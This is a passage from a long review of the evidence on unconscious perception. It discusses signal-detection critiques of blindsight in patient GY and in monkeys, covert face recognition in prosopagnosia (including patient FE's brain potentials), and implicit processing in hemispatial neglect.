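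But these monkeys had learned to tell lights from blanks on the good side. A weak signal could have let them locate a light and still have fallen below the cut-off they learned there.

Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, argued that a fair comparison of forced-choice and yes-or-no tasks needs identical stimuli in both and a measure free of response bias, and that no earlier monkey study had met both conditions. They tested two macaques that had lost the primary visual cortex on one side and answered with eye movements. In the affected half-field, sensitivity was higher in the forced-choice task, whereas in the normal half-field, with lights the animals could barely detect, it was the same in both tasks.

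As with GY, a strict but fixed cut-off cannot cause this gap in sensitivity between the two tasks, so the result counts against the simplest form of Phillips's explanation. Yoshida and Isa also say that the monkeys resemble GY, whose visual experience they describe as completely abolished, but a difference in sensitivity cannot show that no visual experience remains.

### GY in two kinds of test

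The monkey experiment followed the pattern of Azzopardi and Cowey's work with GY. In theory, a person's sensitivity (d′) in a two-interval forced choice is √2 (about 1.41) times their sensitivity in a yes-or-no test, because the second interval provides extra information. Someone with a d′ of 2 in the yes-or-no test should reach about 2.8 in the forced choice.

The usual formula for d′ assumes that the internal signal varies as much on trials with a stimulus as on trials without one, and it gives a misleading figure when that is false. Researchers can avoid the assumption by asking for graded answers, from "surely yes" to "surely no", and plotting hits against false alarms at every possible cut-off. Michel and Lau credit Azzopardi and Cowey with doing this properly. GY's forced choice was better than the √2 rule allows for stationary stimuli on his blind side. The formula does not explain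 this, because the rule held in his good half-field.

Phillips doubts the rule because some studies have found that it also fails for people with normal vision. But that doesn't explain why, for GY, the rule failed only for stationary things on his blind side. Phillips mainly attributes this to the wandering cut-off, which he thinks varies less for moving things because GY has more experience with them.

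Michel and Lau reply that there is no evidence that patients use their blind field in everyday life, or that they use it more for movement than for stationary things. They reverse the explanation, arguing that GY's cut-off for stationary things varies because he is not aware of them. He sometimes reports awareness of movement, and on their account that experience gives him something to set his cut-off by. With stationary things he has no experience to go by, so he keeps trying new settings.

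They add that Phillips's explanation creates a problem. If the wandering cut-off explains the whole gap, then GY's signals from stationary things are as detectable as signals of equal forced-choice strength on his good side, and it is harder to explain why he denies seeing the first but not the second. Phillips can only point to how strange the experience is, which nobody has yet measured independently of the denials.

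### Betting on one's own answers

Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007) proposed betting as an objective measure of awareness that does not rely on reports. The blindsight patient GY said whether a stimulus was present and then bet a high or a low stake on his answer. If he knew when he had seen something, he should have bet high when he was right and low when he was wrong. He was right on 70% of trials but bet this way on only 48%.

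Betting also has a cut-off, however, because a cautious person needs more confidence before risking the larger stake. Phillips also objects that the payoffs made it best always to bet high. Suppose a player can win or lose either £2 or £1 on each trial. Someone who is right 70% of the time gains an average of 80p a trial from high bets and 40p from low ones. Even if he is right only half the time, high bets cost him nothing on average. A player who understood this would bet high every time, and his bets would match whether he was right on 70% of trials, even if he could not tell which answers were right. GY's figure may have been lower because he was timid or had not worked out the odds.

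Persaud and colleagues had GY bet on his answers again in 2011, in the experiment that matched his accuracy across his two half-fields. Michel and Lau point out that he was just as willing to bet on the blind side, so caution cannot explain why he reported awareness so much less often there. But his bets there were a poorer guide to which answers were right. GY seems to have known that he generally did well on his blind side without knowing on which trials.

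This is the best single-patient evidence for the third view, but it supports only the relative claim. GY's bets on the blind side still carried some information about his accuracy. Healthy people also judge their own answers less well than their accuracy would allow, and Phillips notes that the information may fade or pick up noise between the answer and the bet.

Michel and Lau also argue that if GY's vision were merely faint and strange, he should have learned to judge it after decades of living with it and many experiments. People can learn to use very unfamiliar experiences, such as those from devices that turn camera images into sounds or touches. The comparison is imperfect, because someone who depends on such a device has a reason to learn and constantly finds out whether they were right, whereas GY can rely on the intact half of his visual field.

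### Scales with more than two answers

Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, tested whether asking a patient to choose between "seen" and "not seen" could by itself make her appear to have blindsight. GR, a 31-year-old woman, had lost sight in the upper right quarter of her visual field after bleeding in the left occipital lobe. A triangle, a circle or a square appeared for 60 milliseconds to one second. She said whether she had seen it, then which shape it was.

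| GR's report | Shapes named correctly, intact quarter | Shapes named correctly, blind quarter |
|---|---|---|
| "Seen" | 27 of 27 | 6 of 7 |
| "Not seen" | 2 of 6 | 12 of 26 |

On the patient's intact side, her reports clearly predicted whether she was right. On her blind side, the relation was not statistically reliable, and Overgaard and colleagues interpreted this as ordinary blindsight.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with four answers: "not seen", "weak glimpse", "almost clear image" and "clear image". Healthy volunteers had come up with this scale themselves when asked to describe briefly shown shapes. GR's accuracy now rose with the clarity ratings, about as strongly in the blind quarter of the visual field as in the intact one. When the researchers counted only "clear image" as seen, they got nearly the same pattern as in the first version, so GR had apparently used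 "seen" only for clear images in that version.

This supports Phillips, but the first result was less like blindsight than it seems. When the options were "seen" and "not seen", GR was already right on 86% of the blind-side shapes she said she saw and 46% (12 of 26) of the others. This large difference may not have been statistically significant only because she reported seeing just seven shapes. With three shapes to choose from, someone guessing would get 12 or more out of 26 about one time in eight, so the experiment is weak evidence that GR could identify shapes she denied seeing. She was also tested soon after her injury, while Michel and Lau's argument concerns long-studied patients such as GY.

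Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, tested SL, a patient whose left primary visual cortex was completely destroyed, on orientation, colour, contrast and motion, and varied how she reported her experience. Phillips cites the study as evidence that awareness varies with performance. Michel and Lau object that SL scored at chance on four of five tasks but still reported some awareness on more than half the trials.

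In 2019 Garric and colleagues found this pattern in several of eight stroke patients with hemianopia, using a graded scale that allowed for sensations as well as sights. They called it "blindsense" and thought the experience was not visual. In a commentary, Phillips questioned how they had measured both performance and experience, and reinterpreted their cases as degraded conscious vision. In their reply, *Making sense of blindsense* (2020), Garric, Caetta and colleagues agreed that a two-way choice makes patients very conservative and hides conscious experience. They defended graded scales because these fit what patients describe and draw out more liberal answers.

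After that reply, the dispute is mostly about whether the sensations are a kind of vision. Noticing that something is there takes less information than telling what it is. A person can hear someone talking next door without making out a word. Blindsense alone therefore does not show that awareness and perception are separate. To show that, researchers would have to compare the patient's reports of *something* with the patient's performance on a forced-choice test of whether something was there.

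### Does vague awareness explain exact answers?

This difference between noticing and identifying is central to Michel and Lau's reply to Phillips. They base their argument on faint, stationary or slow-moving stimuli, and ask whether GY performs well *because* of any experience he has. He could use a vague sense that something happened to judge which of two intervals contained a disc, but not how a line was tilted.

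Phillips attributes some successful discriminations to cues such as how suddenly something stands out. This explanation works for GY's colour judgements but less well for his judgements of the direction of movement, which are often almost perfect. Phillips can say that GY experiences the direction itself, since GY matched movement on the two sides. But GY could not match stationary patterns. Once a pattern on the good side had enough contrast to be visible, he called it "visual" and said it did not match what he was aware of on the blind side.

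Positive reports are also open to doubt. Michel and Lau suggest that a patient may learn to recognise by-products of seeing, such as a tendency for his eyes to move, and so know that something appeared without having seen it. *Conscious vision in blindness* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that one patient, FS, reported an unbroken moving bar across his blind region even when a cover hid that part of the bar, which shows that his brain was filling in what was missing.

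### Why reports differ when accuracy is equal

GY reported awareness on 43% of trials in his sighted field and 3% in his blind field, though he was equally accurate in both. Michel and Lau take this as the clearest sign that awareness can differ when performance is equal. Phillips answers that people can reach equal accuracy by different means. A colour-blind driver can tell that a traffic light is red from its position, while another driver can tell from its colour. They do equally well, but the light looks different to them. If things look different in GY's two fields, he may use different criteria for reporting awareness in each.

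Michel and Lau cite evidence that healthy people are bad at keeping different criteria for different places. If GY is like them, he would use one criterion for both sides. Michel and Lau raise this against Phillips, but a single criterion could also produce GY's reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that signals on the good side average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and those on the blind side average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Sensitivity is 1.5 on both sides. If GY reports awareness whenever the signal passes 1.7, he will report it on about 42% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. This would fit a remark by Peters and colleagues that people who say they don't see something may mean that it is hard to see compared with other things in the experiment.

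Michel and Lau's stronger point is that GY's reports also vary within the blind field with the target's contrast, speed and position, with no matching change in accuracy. They think it is ad hoc to explain each change by supposing that his experience becomes less visual.

Some of this could arise because accuracy cannot go above 100%. If d′ falls from 4 to 3, a person's score in a two-interval forced choice falls only from 99.8% to 98%, but with a fixed cut-off of 3, their reports of awareness fall from 84% to 50%. This does not explain the results of DB, whose performance sometimes improved when Weiskrantz set conditions that removed all acknowledged experience. Phillips predicts that accuracy and reports should rise and fall together if the criterion is fixed, so DB's results go against that prediction unless his criterion also moved.

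There is also an objection to matching as a method. *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* compares matching to studying whether height helps people at basketball while holding the length of their bones constant. Tall people have longer bones, so the control removes much of what the researcher wants to study. Michel and Lau answer that awareness and performance sometimes dissociate, as in blindsight. That answer assumes the third view of blindsight, so it cannot support that view.

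### Is every shift of criterion a matter of response?

Phillips's argument works only if the cut-off determines what patients say. Michel and Lau propose instead an earlier cut-off that determines what patients experience. In support, they note that nerve cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is in sight, yet people don't have faint experiences of elephants when this happens.

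The usual calculations cannot distinguish the two cut-offs, since raising either one produces more denials and leaves d′ unchanged. Michel and Lau therefore list cases in which a change in perception shifts the measured criterion. In one illusion, two beeps make a single flash look like two flashes, and the measured criterion shifts. In another, two crossing discs seem to bounce off each other if a sound plays as they meet. The apparent collision can produce adaptation specific to one place on the retina, which suggests that it arises within vision and not in the choice of an answer.

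Animal experiments support the same conclusion. Jin and Glickfeld (2019) used light to alter the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex of mice, which shifted the measured criterion in either direction but hardly changed sensitivity. The changes came unpredictably from one presentation to the next, too quickly for the mice to have adjusted their answering strategy.

These findings refute any general rule that a change in criterion is only a change in response. But none of them comes from a blindsight patient, whereas Phillips has evidence from two, GY and EY, whose reports changed with the wording of the question. New wording can hardly change what a damaged visual system lets through. Michel and Lau can accept this, since they think blindsight involves both a cut-off for experience and a cut-off for answering, and that a person normally sets the second near the first. On this view,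 new instructions would move only the cut-off for answering.

Phillips also thinks that if visual systems can be said to have decision criteria of their own, these should be distinguished from the person's criteria. Michel and Lau reply that if every criterion shift counts as non-perceptual by definition, no result could show a difference in awareness at equal sensitivity.

### What the eyes show

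Researchers have also looked for signs of awareness that do not depend on the patient's report. In *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025) recorded pupil size, blinks and microsaccades, the tiny eye movements people make while holding their gaze still. They tested eight healthy people and eight patients with cerebral blindness, which is caused by damage to the visual pathway beyond the relay between eye and cortex.

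Kronemer and colleagues showed patients images for three seconds each, on either the sighted or the blind side. Patients pressed a key for red targets and ignored the other images. After each block of 40 trials, they said whether they had seen or sensed anything on either side. The researchers classed four patients as aware because they reported awareness on more than 10% of blind-side trials, and four as unaware because they reported less.

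Non-target images on the sighted side made the pupils shrink and briefly changed the rate of blinks and microsaccades, as they did in healthy people. On the blind side, the aware group showed a weaker and shorter version of this pattern, and the unaware group as a whole did not show it. A computer program that used the eye recordings to distinguish images from blanks was right on 67% of sighted-side trials, where chance was 50%. On the blind side it did not reliably beat chance for either group, though it did better for the aware patients than for the unaware ones.

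Pupil responses may also reflect what the aware patients experienced. When images appeared on the sighted side, the pupils shrank most for a white image, less for one that only looked bright because of an illusion, and least for a similar image without the illusion. On the blind side, the responses to the three images did not differ, which fits the patients' descriptions of vague or washed-out impressions.

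The patients were sorted into groups only roughly. Two of the four aware patients reported over 90% of the targets on the blind side, and the researchers could not find any place on the screen where these two saw nothing. They still had some conscious sight at the tested places, though it was impaired, so part of the difference between the groups may reflect how much sight each patient had left.

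The most informative case was P4, who was blind in the upper right quarter of his visual field and at first reported none of the targets there. His eyes responded to them, so the researchers interviewed him again. He described occasional feelings of movement, clicking, vibration or static noise, which he had taken to be random. The researchers told him to press a key whenever he had any such sensation, whether or not he thought an image had caused it. He responded to 54% of the targets and never when there was none. When he had to choose between two possible orientations of the target, he was right on 34 of 54 trials (63%), somewhat better than guessing.

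P4's case gives a reason for denying awareness that neither view had emphasized. He had never connected his sensations with the images, so he could deny awareness without having a strict criterion for how strong an experience must be. A researcher who accepted his first answers would have recorded no awareness, and older studies that relied on yes-or-no reports may have made the same mistake. But a vibration does not reveal which way a target is turned, and P4 attributed his correct choices to "instinct". On Michel and Lau's view, that part of his performance still happened without awareness.

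Another patient, P5, showed why eye measures cannot replace reports. Her blinks and microsaccades responded to images on her blind side much as they did to images on her sighted side, but she reported seeing something only about a dozen times in the experiment. Kronemer and colleagues say these responses may reflect unconscious processing or awareness that she did not report. Researchers learn which eye responses go with awareness by comparing them with people's reports, so when the two disagree, the eye responses cannot show that the report is wrong.

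### What would decide between the two views

To settle the question, an experiment would have to remove the word "seen", the option of a cautious bet, and any difference between the good and blind sides. Peters and Lau's betting task with healthy people comes close, and showing a pattern in both intervals would answer Phillips's objection to it.

For example, a patient such as GY might see a faint striped patch in the same part of his blind field in each of two intervals, with higher contrast in one. He would judge the tilt each time, with the contrasts set so that he was right about 90% of the time in one interval and 60% in the other. He would then choose which of the two answers to be paid for. Because he is only comparing his answers, he needs no cut-off, and he cannot play safe by betting low.

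If a single conscious signal underlies all of GY's abilities, he should usually choose the better interval, about as often as he does with equally accurate judgements on his good side. If his choices were at chance over many trials while his tilt judgements stayed at 90% and 60%, the signal that guided his answers would not be available for judging them. That result would be very hard to explain as reluctance to report. If he usually chose the better interval, the result would be less conclusive, because defenders of unconscious vision could say that he followed a hunch, as Berger and Mylopoulos said of the healthy volunteers.

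## Does covert face recognition use the same system as ordinary recognition?

Patients' caution about saying "yes" matters less in covert face recognition than in blindsight. The harder question is which part of the recognition system produces the covert signs. If covert and ordinary recognition share one system, damage to face perception should weaken both, and a patient who shows one covert sign should usually show the others, whereas if covert recognition has its own route, a patient might show only some of them.

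### Recognising faces with help

In 1990 Sergent and Poncet briefly brought a prosopagnosic patient, PV, from covert to overt recognition. PV had recognised no face for 15 years, but she knew a great deal about the people whose faces she could not recognise, and she showed the usual signs of covert recognition. Pitcher and colleagues report that she could name none of eight faces shown together until Sergent and Poncet told her that all eight people had the same profession. She then said they were politicians, named seven and gave specific details of the eighth's life. She also named all eight faces in a group of actors, but she recognised no singers or television personalities. When she later saw the faces from all four groups one at a time, she recognised nobody, not even the people she had just named.

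PH and two other patients, PC and ET, also recognised people in some categories but not others. PH could still name single faces shortly afterwards, but two months later he could name none.

These results, called provoked overt recognition, fit a weakened link better than a severed one. Pitcher and colleagues say that the reports severely challenged the disconnection view, and that explanations based on a damaged system became popular instead. A damaged system would also explain why the benefit was brief, since the extra activation dies away once the group of faces is no longer shown. Burton's program may explain why PV recognised either a whole group or nobody in it, because a few faces that pass the threshold can help others with the same occupation to pass it.

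Pitcher and colleagues also tried to help Herschel by showing him six photographs of the same person together. In the first session, this let him identify three of the six famous people he had failed to recognise from any single photograph: Charles III, Paul McCartney and the politician Priti Patel. Five weeks later he again missed six people, and the grouped photographs helped only with McCartney. He never claimed to know a stranger. The researchers suggest that several photographs activate the same face unit, one contributing a typical hairstyle and another a typical expression, until the unit is active enough for recognition.

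A group of photographs also gives Herschel six more chances to recognise the person. Suppose he has a one in ten chance of recognising any photograph each time he sees it. He will then miss all six single photographs of a person about 53% of the time, and recognise at least one of the same six in the group about 47% of the time, without combining information across them. However, Pitcher and colleagues point out that he did not generally improve on a second run through the single photographs. On either explanation, his damaged system sometimes provides enough information for him to recognise someone.

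### How much perception covert recognition needs

Schweinberger and Burton (2003), in *Covert recognition and the neural system for face processing*, analysed reported cases of prosopagnosia and concluded that covert recognition requires some successful encoding of faces, meaning a description of the face good enough to match against memory. They were commenting on two new case reports, both of which attributed covert and overt recognition to the same mechanism. In one of these, Sperber and Spinnler described a patient whose covert recognition gradually disappeared as the temporal lobe degenerated.

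The need for encoding does not by itself favour the second view over the first, because even an intact memory for faces is useless if the brain cannot encode the face in front of it. It is better evidence against a covert route that works independently of ordinary face perception. Farah and colleagues hold that prosopagnosia always starts with damaged perception. But if the patients who perceive faces best are the ones with covert recognition, the injury that stops them naming people may affect a stage after perception, as it does in Burton's program. Farah could reply that covert recognition survives mild perceptual damage but not severe damage.

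Good encoding may not be enough for covert recognition, either. *Residual fMRI sensitivity for identity changes in acquired prosopagnosia* includes a 24-year-old woman who had trouble recognising faces after surgeons removed her right amygdala and hippocampus to treat epilepsy. She scored normally on a standard test of matching unfamiliar faces, though not on harder discriminations. She showed no covert recognition when she had to choose between faces after being given a name, or sort faces by occupation. But both tasks test identity directly, and the second view predicts that a signal may be too weak to show up on direct tests and still affect reaction times.

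### Recognition without the skin response

The four patients in Tranel and Damasio's study who recognized faces normally but lacked the usual skin response had damage on both sides of the ventromedial frontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Together with the prosopagnosic patients, they form a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs one ability and spares another, and a different injury does the reverse. A difference in difficulty alone cannot explain this pattern, because if the skin response were only an easier test of the same knowledge, anyone who could name a face should also show the response.

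Tranel and Damasio concluded that the brain processes a face's emotional value and the facts about the person in separate, parallel systems. However, a single recognition system could produce both results if it feeds into the ventromedial cortex. Damage to this area also reduces skin responses to other emotionally arousing things, so the frontal patients may have recognised people normally but lost a later step that leads to sweating. In the prosopagnosic patients that step would still work, and a signal too weak for naming might be enough to trigger it. The frontal patients' results show that the skin response needs something that naming does not, so a flat response is poor evidence that a person has failed to recognise a face.

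Capgras delusion supports the same conclusion. Patients believe that an impostor has replaced someone they know, often a husband or wife. They agree that the supposed impostor looks exactly like the real person, but their skin responses to familiar faces are reduced. According to one explanation, the face looks right but does not arouse the usual feeling, so the patient concludes that it belongs to somebody else. The missing response cannot be the whole cause, because Tranel and Damasio's patients with frontal damage also lacked it and still recognised people normally.

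Schweinberger and Burton infer from studies of Capgras delusion and prosopagnosia that skin conductance and behavioural signs of covert recognition depend on partly different mechanisms. This may be because priming a name with another person's face depends on stored facts about the two people, while a skin conductance response requires only that the face matters to the person looking at it. A patient could therefore lose one sign and keep the other.

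### Patient FE

This seems to have happened to FE, the patient described in *Brain Potentials Reflect Residual Face Processing in a Case of Prosopagnosia* (Bobes, Lopera and colleagues, 2004). A head injury in 1983 caused bleeding in both hemispheres and a two-week coma. When FE woke, he could recognise his wife and children by their voices but not by their faces. Fifteen years later he recognised one of 50 family photographs and none of eight celebrities. The injury had destroyed most of the right fusiform gyrus and much of the left. Even so, he scored about as well as healthy people on tests of face perception, such as matching faces and judging age.

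Bobes and colleagues recorded event-related potentials, small changes in scalp voltage that follow a stimulus. In healthy people, a wave called the N170 peaks a little under a fifth of a second after a picture appears. It is larger for faces than for objects and does not depend on whether the face is familiar. FE had a clear N170, though it was larger on the left side than on the right, the reverse of the usual pattern. Together with his test scores, this suggests that his brain still encoded faces well, as one would expect from Schweinberger and Burton's analysis.

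The researchers then looked for the P300, a later wave that follows rare or significant events. They mixed photographs of 16 people from FE's family circle with photographs of 84 strangers and asked him to pick out the familiar ones. He called every face unfamiliar, while his wife picked out all 16. Yet the family faces produced a P300 in both FE and his wife. They produced none in volunteers who knew nobody in the photographs, so the P300 was not caused by some other difference between the two sets of pictures.

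FE's brain responses to family and strangers began to differ after about 425 milliseconds, and his wife's did so after about 485. Damage to the visual part of Farah's network makes it settle more slowly, so on that model covert recognition should come late. Researchers had earlier reported a late P300 (about 700 milliseconds) in PC, but they compared him with healthy people who did somewhat different tasks. Bobes and colleagues consider that comparison unreliable because the P300 comes later when a task is harder.

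Their own comparison has a weakness too, because FE's P300 to family faces was strongest over the front and centre of the head, and his wife's further back. The injury had not simply distorted the recordings, since FE produced an ordinary P300 when he had to spot upside-down faces, which he did easily. His response to family faces resembled a frontal wave that researchers associate with automatic reactions. This wave usually comes earlier than the ordinary P300, so its timing does not prove that FE's brain identified his relatives as fast as his wife's did.

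FE's skin responses were also larger to familiar faces than to strangers' faces, but the difference just missed statistical significance. When the researchers counted only the people whose names he had rated as very familiar, the responses were about twice as large as those to strangers, and the difference was significant. Across the familiar faces, the skin response correlated with how warmly he felt about the person (0.79), and the P300 correlated with how well he knew the person (about 0.5 in each of three recordings). Bobes and colleagues suggest that both responses come partly from one pathway that processes emotional or social value. But the people FE knew best were his wife, children and grandchildren, so these ratings can't be used to separate the effects of knowing someone from those of being fond of them.

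FE also chose between a relative's face and a stranger's in 14 pairs, four times over, with a different question each time.

| Question | Relative chosen, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Which person can you confidently recognise? | 8 |
| Which seems nicer? | 9 |
| Which is more trustworthy? | 10 |
| Which could be an acquaintance? | 12 |

Bobes and colleagues count the last two results as better than chance and conclude that emotional cues guided him. Someone guessing would get 12 or more right about once in 150 attempts, but would get 10 or more right about once in 11, so the result for trustworthiness is weak. The four scores are also close enough that FE may have used the same faint information whatever the question. He said afterwards that he had only guessed and that no face had felt familiar.

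FE showed other signs of covert recognition, but his responses gave no evidence of it in a task modelled on the one in which faces had primed names. A defender of the second view could say that priming needs more information than a skin response does, and that FE had too little left for priming. That does not explain Capgras delusion, in which patients can say whom a face resembles but have a reduced skin response to it.

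### Two routes from a face

Bobes and colleagues explain FE's results with a model that Breen, Caine and Coltheart proposed in 2000. In this model, a face first activates its own face unit, as in Burton's program. One route then leads to the person unit, and from there to a feeling of familiarity and facts about the person. A second route leads to a system that evaluates the person's emotional significance and can trigger a skin response. Damage to this second route would produce the abnormal responses in Capgras delusion. In prosopagnosia, the face units are partly damaged or their links to the person units are weak.

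The model can accommodate both PH and FE. If PH's links to the person units were only weak, some activation could still reach those units and prime names. If FE's links were almost gone, he would keep the skin response but lose the priming. The model also has a connection from the emotional system to the person units, which might explain how FE could pick out a possible acquaintance without feeling that he knew anyone.

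On this account, covert and ordinary recognition use the same system up to the face unit and then separate. As in the first view, covert signs can come from a route the injury has spared. But this route carries information about the person's significance, and FE's brain may have registered that a face mattered without retrieving whose it was.

Valdés-Sosa, Bobes and colleagues later scanned FE to trace the route (*Covert face recognition without the fusiform-temporal pathways*, 2011). The injury had destroyed the face-selective areas of both fusiform gyri and disrupted the fibres from the visual areas to the front of the temporal lobes. Other face-selective areas had survived at the back of the brain and, outside the main visual system, in the posterior cingulate and orbitofrontal cortex. In the right hemisphere, a partly preserved tract connected the back of the brain to the frontal lobe.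 FE's covert recognition therefore could not have come from weak activity along the usual route.

His case may not be typical. Brain scans of another prosopagnosic patient suggested that the fusiform face area takes part in covert as well as overt recognition. The researchers thought this patient failed to recognise faces because the right fusiform gyrus was not working with the prefrontal cortex, an explanation much closer to the first view.

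### People who never recognised faces normally

Farah's network and Burton's program both model people who once recognized faces normally. Someone with developmental prosopagnosia may never have formed memories of faces, so on these models covert recognition might not occur.

Early studies gave mixed results, so Avidan and Behrmann, in *Implicit familiarity processing in congenital prosopagnosia*, tested six people with lifelong prosopagnosia and no known brain injury. (They call the condition congenital to distinguish it from cases caused by early brain damage.) The participants saw two photographs in succession and said whether they showed the same person. They were slower and less accurate than healthy volunteers, but like them they did better with famous faces than with unknown ones. With famous faces that they had failed to recognise in a separate questionnaire, their performance fell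 between the two.

PH showed the same advantage, but these participants had never recognised faces normally. Avidan and Behrmann conclude that the participants had formed some memory of famous faces. But the questionnaire contained one photograph of each celebrity, and the matching task used several. Herschel recognised some photographs of a person and missed others, so the participants may have consciously recognised, in the matching task, a few faces that the researchers had counted as unrecognised.

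Eimer, Gosling and Duchaine (2012), in *Electrophysiological markers of covert face recognition in developmental prosopagnosia*, avoided this problem by asking participants to judge the familiarity of every face while recording their brain potentials. In six of the 12 participants, famous faces that the person did not recognise still produced a distinctive response. The other six showed no such response, so covert recognition varies among people with developmental prosopagnosia, as it does among those with brain damage.

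In some people with developmental prosopagnosia, the fault may lie in the connections between brain areas. *The Neural Correlates of Developmental Prosopagnosia*, a 2023 review, describes a brain-scanning experiment in which six people with the condition showed normal adaptation to faces, meaning that brain activity changed as usual when a face was repeated. In healthy people, areas near the midline of the brain responded differently to famous and unknown faces, but in these six they did not. Another study in the review found reduced integrity in fibre tracts that run forward from the visual areas. These findings fit a weakened connection better than a failure to encode faces, though the groups were very small.

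Skin conductance in developmental prosopagnosia may follow emotional value more than identity. Researchers recorded it in a 61-year-old man with the condition and ten people of about his age while they looked at 15 famous faces and 30 new ones. The comparison group responded more to the famous faces. The man did not, but his responses correlated (−0.61) with his ratings of how he felt about the celebrities, which he gave from their names. The researchers concluded that his brain was covertly processing what the faces meant to him emotionally, without registering that they were familiar.

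The correlation was negative, so the man responded more to the celebrities he rated lower, whereas FE responded more to the people he rated higher. Arousal could explain both results, since the face of a disliked politician may be as arousing as that of a loved grandson. But the man's correlation is based on 15 famous faces at most. To find out whether the skin response ever depends on identity alone, researchers would have to test patients with the faces of people they know well but have no feelings about.

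## How much of an unnoticed object does a neglect patient take in?

A person with prosopagnosia knows that he is looking at a face, even if he can't tell whose it is, but a patient with neglect or extinction may not know that anything is there. The patient's brain might register only the object's presence or rough shape, or it might also identify the object and work out its meaning. Several well-known experiments seem to show that the brain does process the meaning.

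### The burning house

In 1988 Marshall and Halligan showed a woman with left-sided neglect two drawings of a house, one with flames on its left side. She could not tell the drawings apart. They then made her say which house she would prefer to live in. Finke, Bucher and colleagues (2009) report in *Inhibitory and facilitatory location priming in patients with left-sided visual hemi-neglect* that on almost all trials she chose the house that was not on fire.

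Her consistency is good evidence that her brain registered something about the flames, provided that the burning house did not always appear in the same place. She could not have kept choosing the same house without some way of telling the two apart. The result became famous partly because choosing the *safe* house suggests her brain had identified the flames as fire. But the direction of her preference is only one observation, however many times she chose. If her brain had detected a difference without identifying it, she might have settled on either house, with an even chance of it being the safe one. She may also have preferred the house without flames because it is the plainer drawing.

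To test for meaning, researchers need several pairs of pictures, and in some pairs the sensible choice must be the more elaborate drawing. An early follow-up, *Break-Down of Perceptual Awareness in Unilateral Neglect* (Bisiach and Rusconi, 1990), tested four patients who could not detect differences on the left side of paired drawings and found that the differences only sometimes influenced their preferences. *Seeing without a Scene*, a 2024 review, says only that patients may call a whole object and a damaged one identical and still prefer the undamaged one.

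Patients who prefer one of two houses they call identical sometimes make up a reason. They might say, for example, that one house has more room. Neurologists call such sincere inventions confabulations. Manning and Kartsounis compared the performance of a man with neglect on the burning-house test with that of earlier patients. They suggested that the confabulations reflect how much of the left side a patient has registered below awareness. If so, a patient who worried about heat would have registered more than one who mentioned room. But an examiner who knows about the flames can find a hint of them in almost any reason, so the person who judges the reasons should not know which drawing the patient chose.

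### Same or different?

Volpe, LeDoux and Gazzaniga (1979) tested patients with extinction who could not name the left-hand item but judged quite accurately whether it was the same as the right-hand one. Their accuracy suggests, but does not prove, that they had fully identified the left-hand item but could not become aware of what it was.

Farah, Monheit and Wallace (1991) objected that saying "same" or "different" takes less information than naming. Suppose there are 20 objects, ten round and ten long, and the patient takes in only whether the left-hand object is round or long. If he tries to name it, he must guess among ten objects and will be right 10% of the time. If he compares it with the right-hand object, which he sees clearly, he can say "same" when the outlines agree and "different" when they differ. He will then be right whenever the objects match and on slightly more than half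 of the other trials, or about 76% of the time overall if matches make up half the trials.

Suppose the examiner instead shows him two objects and asks which was on the left. He knows the answer if the outlines differ and guesses otherwise. His score is again 76%, so the gap disappears when both tests offer two possible answers.

Farah, Monheit and Wallace tested both parts of this argument. When the left side of the display was degraded, healthy people also did better at comparing the items than at naming the left-hand one. Patients lost their advantage on the comparison when the identification test was matched to it.

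A later experiment by Verfaellie and colleagues (1995) gave less clear results. Esterman, McGlinchey-Berroth and colleagues report in *Aware and Unaware Perception in Hemispatial Neglect* that some of its patients compared items across the two sides better than chance but were at chance when choosing the left-hand item from two options. Others were above chance on both tests and did equally well on them. The scores cannot show whether these patients consciously saw part of the left-hand item or whether covert information helped them on both tests.

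### Patterns and positions

The case for covert processing is easiest to make for simple visual organisation. Shomstein, Kimchi and colleagues, in *Perceptual grouping operates independently of attentional selection*, tested eight patients with neglect and ten healthy people. They showed two small checkerboards, one after the other, on the right of the screen and asked whether they matched. They also showed dots on the left, which participants could ignore. The dots formed rows or columns in some blocks and a cross or a square in others.

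Every dot changed colour between the first display and the second, so only the grouping of the dots could reveal whether the pattern had changed. If the brain had grouped the unattended dots, a change in their pattern should make it easier to answer "different" about the checkerboards and harder to answer "same".

The patients showed this effect when the dots were on their neglected side. Dots that agreed with the right answer shortened their response times for "different" responses by about 10.6%, compared with 5.5% for the healthy people. For "same" responses, the figures were 5.6% for the patients and −1.7% for the healthy people. The researchers suggest that patients may be worse at filtering out unattended things on the left.

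The four patients with the worst neglect showed as large an effect as the four with milder neglect. But even the four with the worst neglect responded to about half the targets on the left in a separate detection test, and no one was asked in the main experiment what they had seen of the dots. The patients also needed the first display for about 0.6 seconds on average, which is long enough to glance left. Shomstein and colleagues answer that people with severe neglect rarely look left when there is something on the right, and that glancing away would have spoiled their answers on a difficult task. That is plausible, but it relies on other patients' eye movements.

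Visual illusions provide similar evidence. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line with arrowheads at its ends looks longer or shorter depending on which way the arrowheads point. According to *Seeing without a Scene*, these illusions can arise even when the patient is unaware of the parts that cause them.

Information about position may be more fragile. Kristjánsson and colleagues (2005) had two patients find an odd-coloured item among others, and the patients were faster when it appeared in the same place as on the previous trial. The benefit occurred on both sides when the display stayed on the screen. When the display was brief, so that the patients sometimes missed items on the left, Finke and colleagues report that the benefit depended on their having noticed the earlier item. In their own study, Finke and colleagues found normal-sized benefits in 14 more patients, but the displays also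 stayed in view until the patient responded, so these patients may well have seen every item.

One would expect this pattern from the anatomy. The lesions that cause neglect usually spare the ventral visual pathway, which runs along the underside of the brain and identifies objects. They tend to affect the dorsal pathway, which runs up to the parietal lobe and processes where things are.

### The meaning of words and pictures

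If the pathway that identifies objects still works, an unnoticed picture might activate knowledge about what it shows. Berti and Rizzolatti (1992) found that patients sorted a picture on the right into its category faster when the unnoticed picture on the left belonged to the same category.

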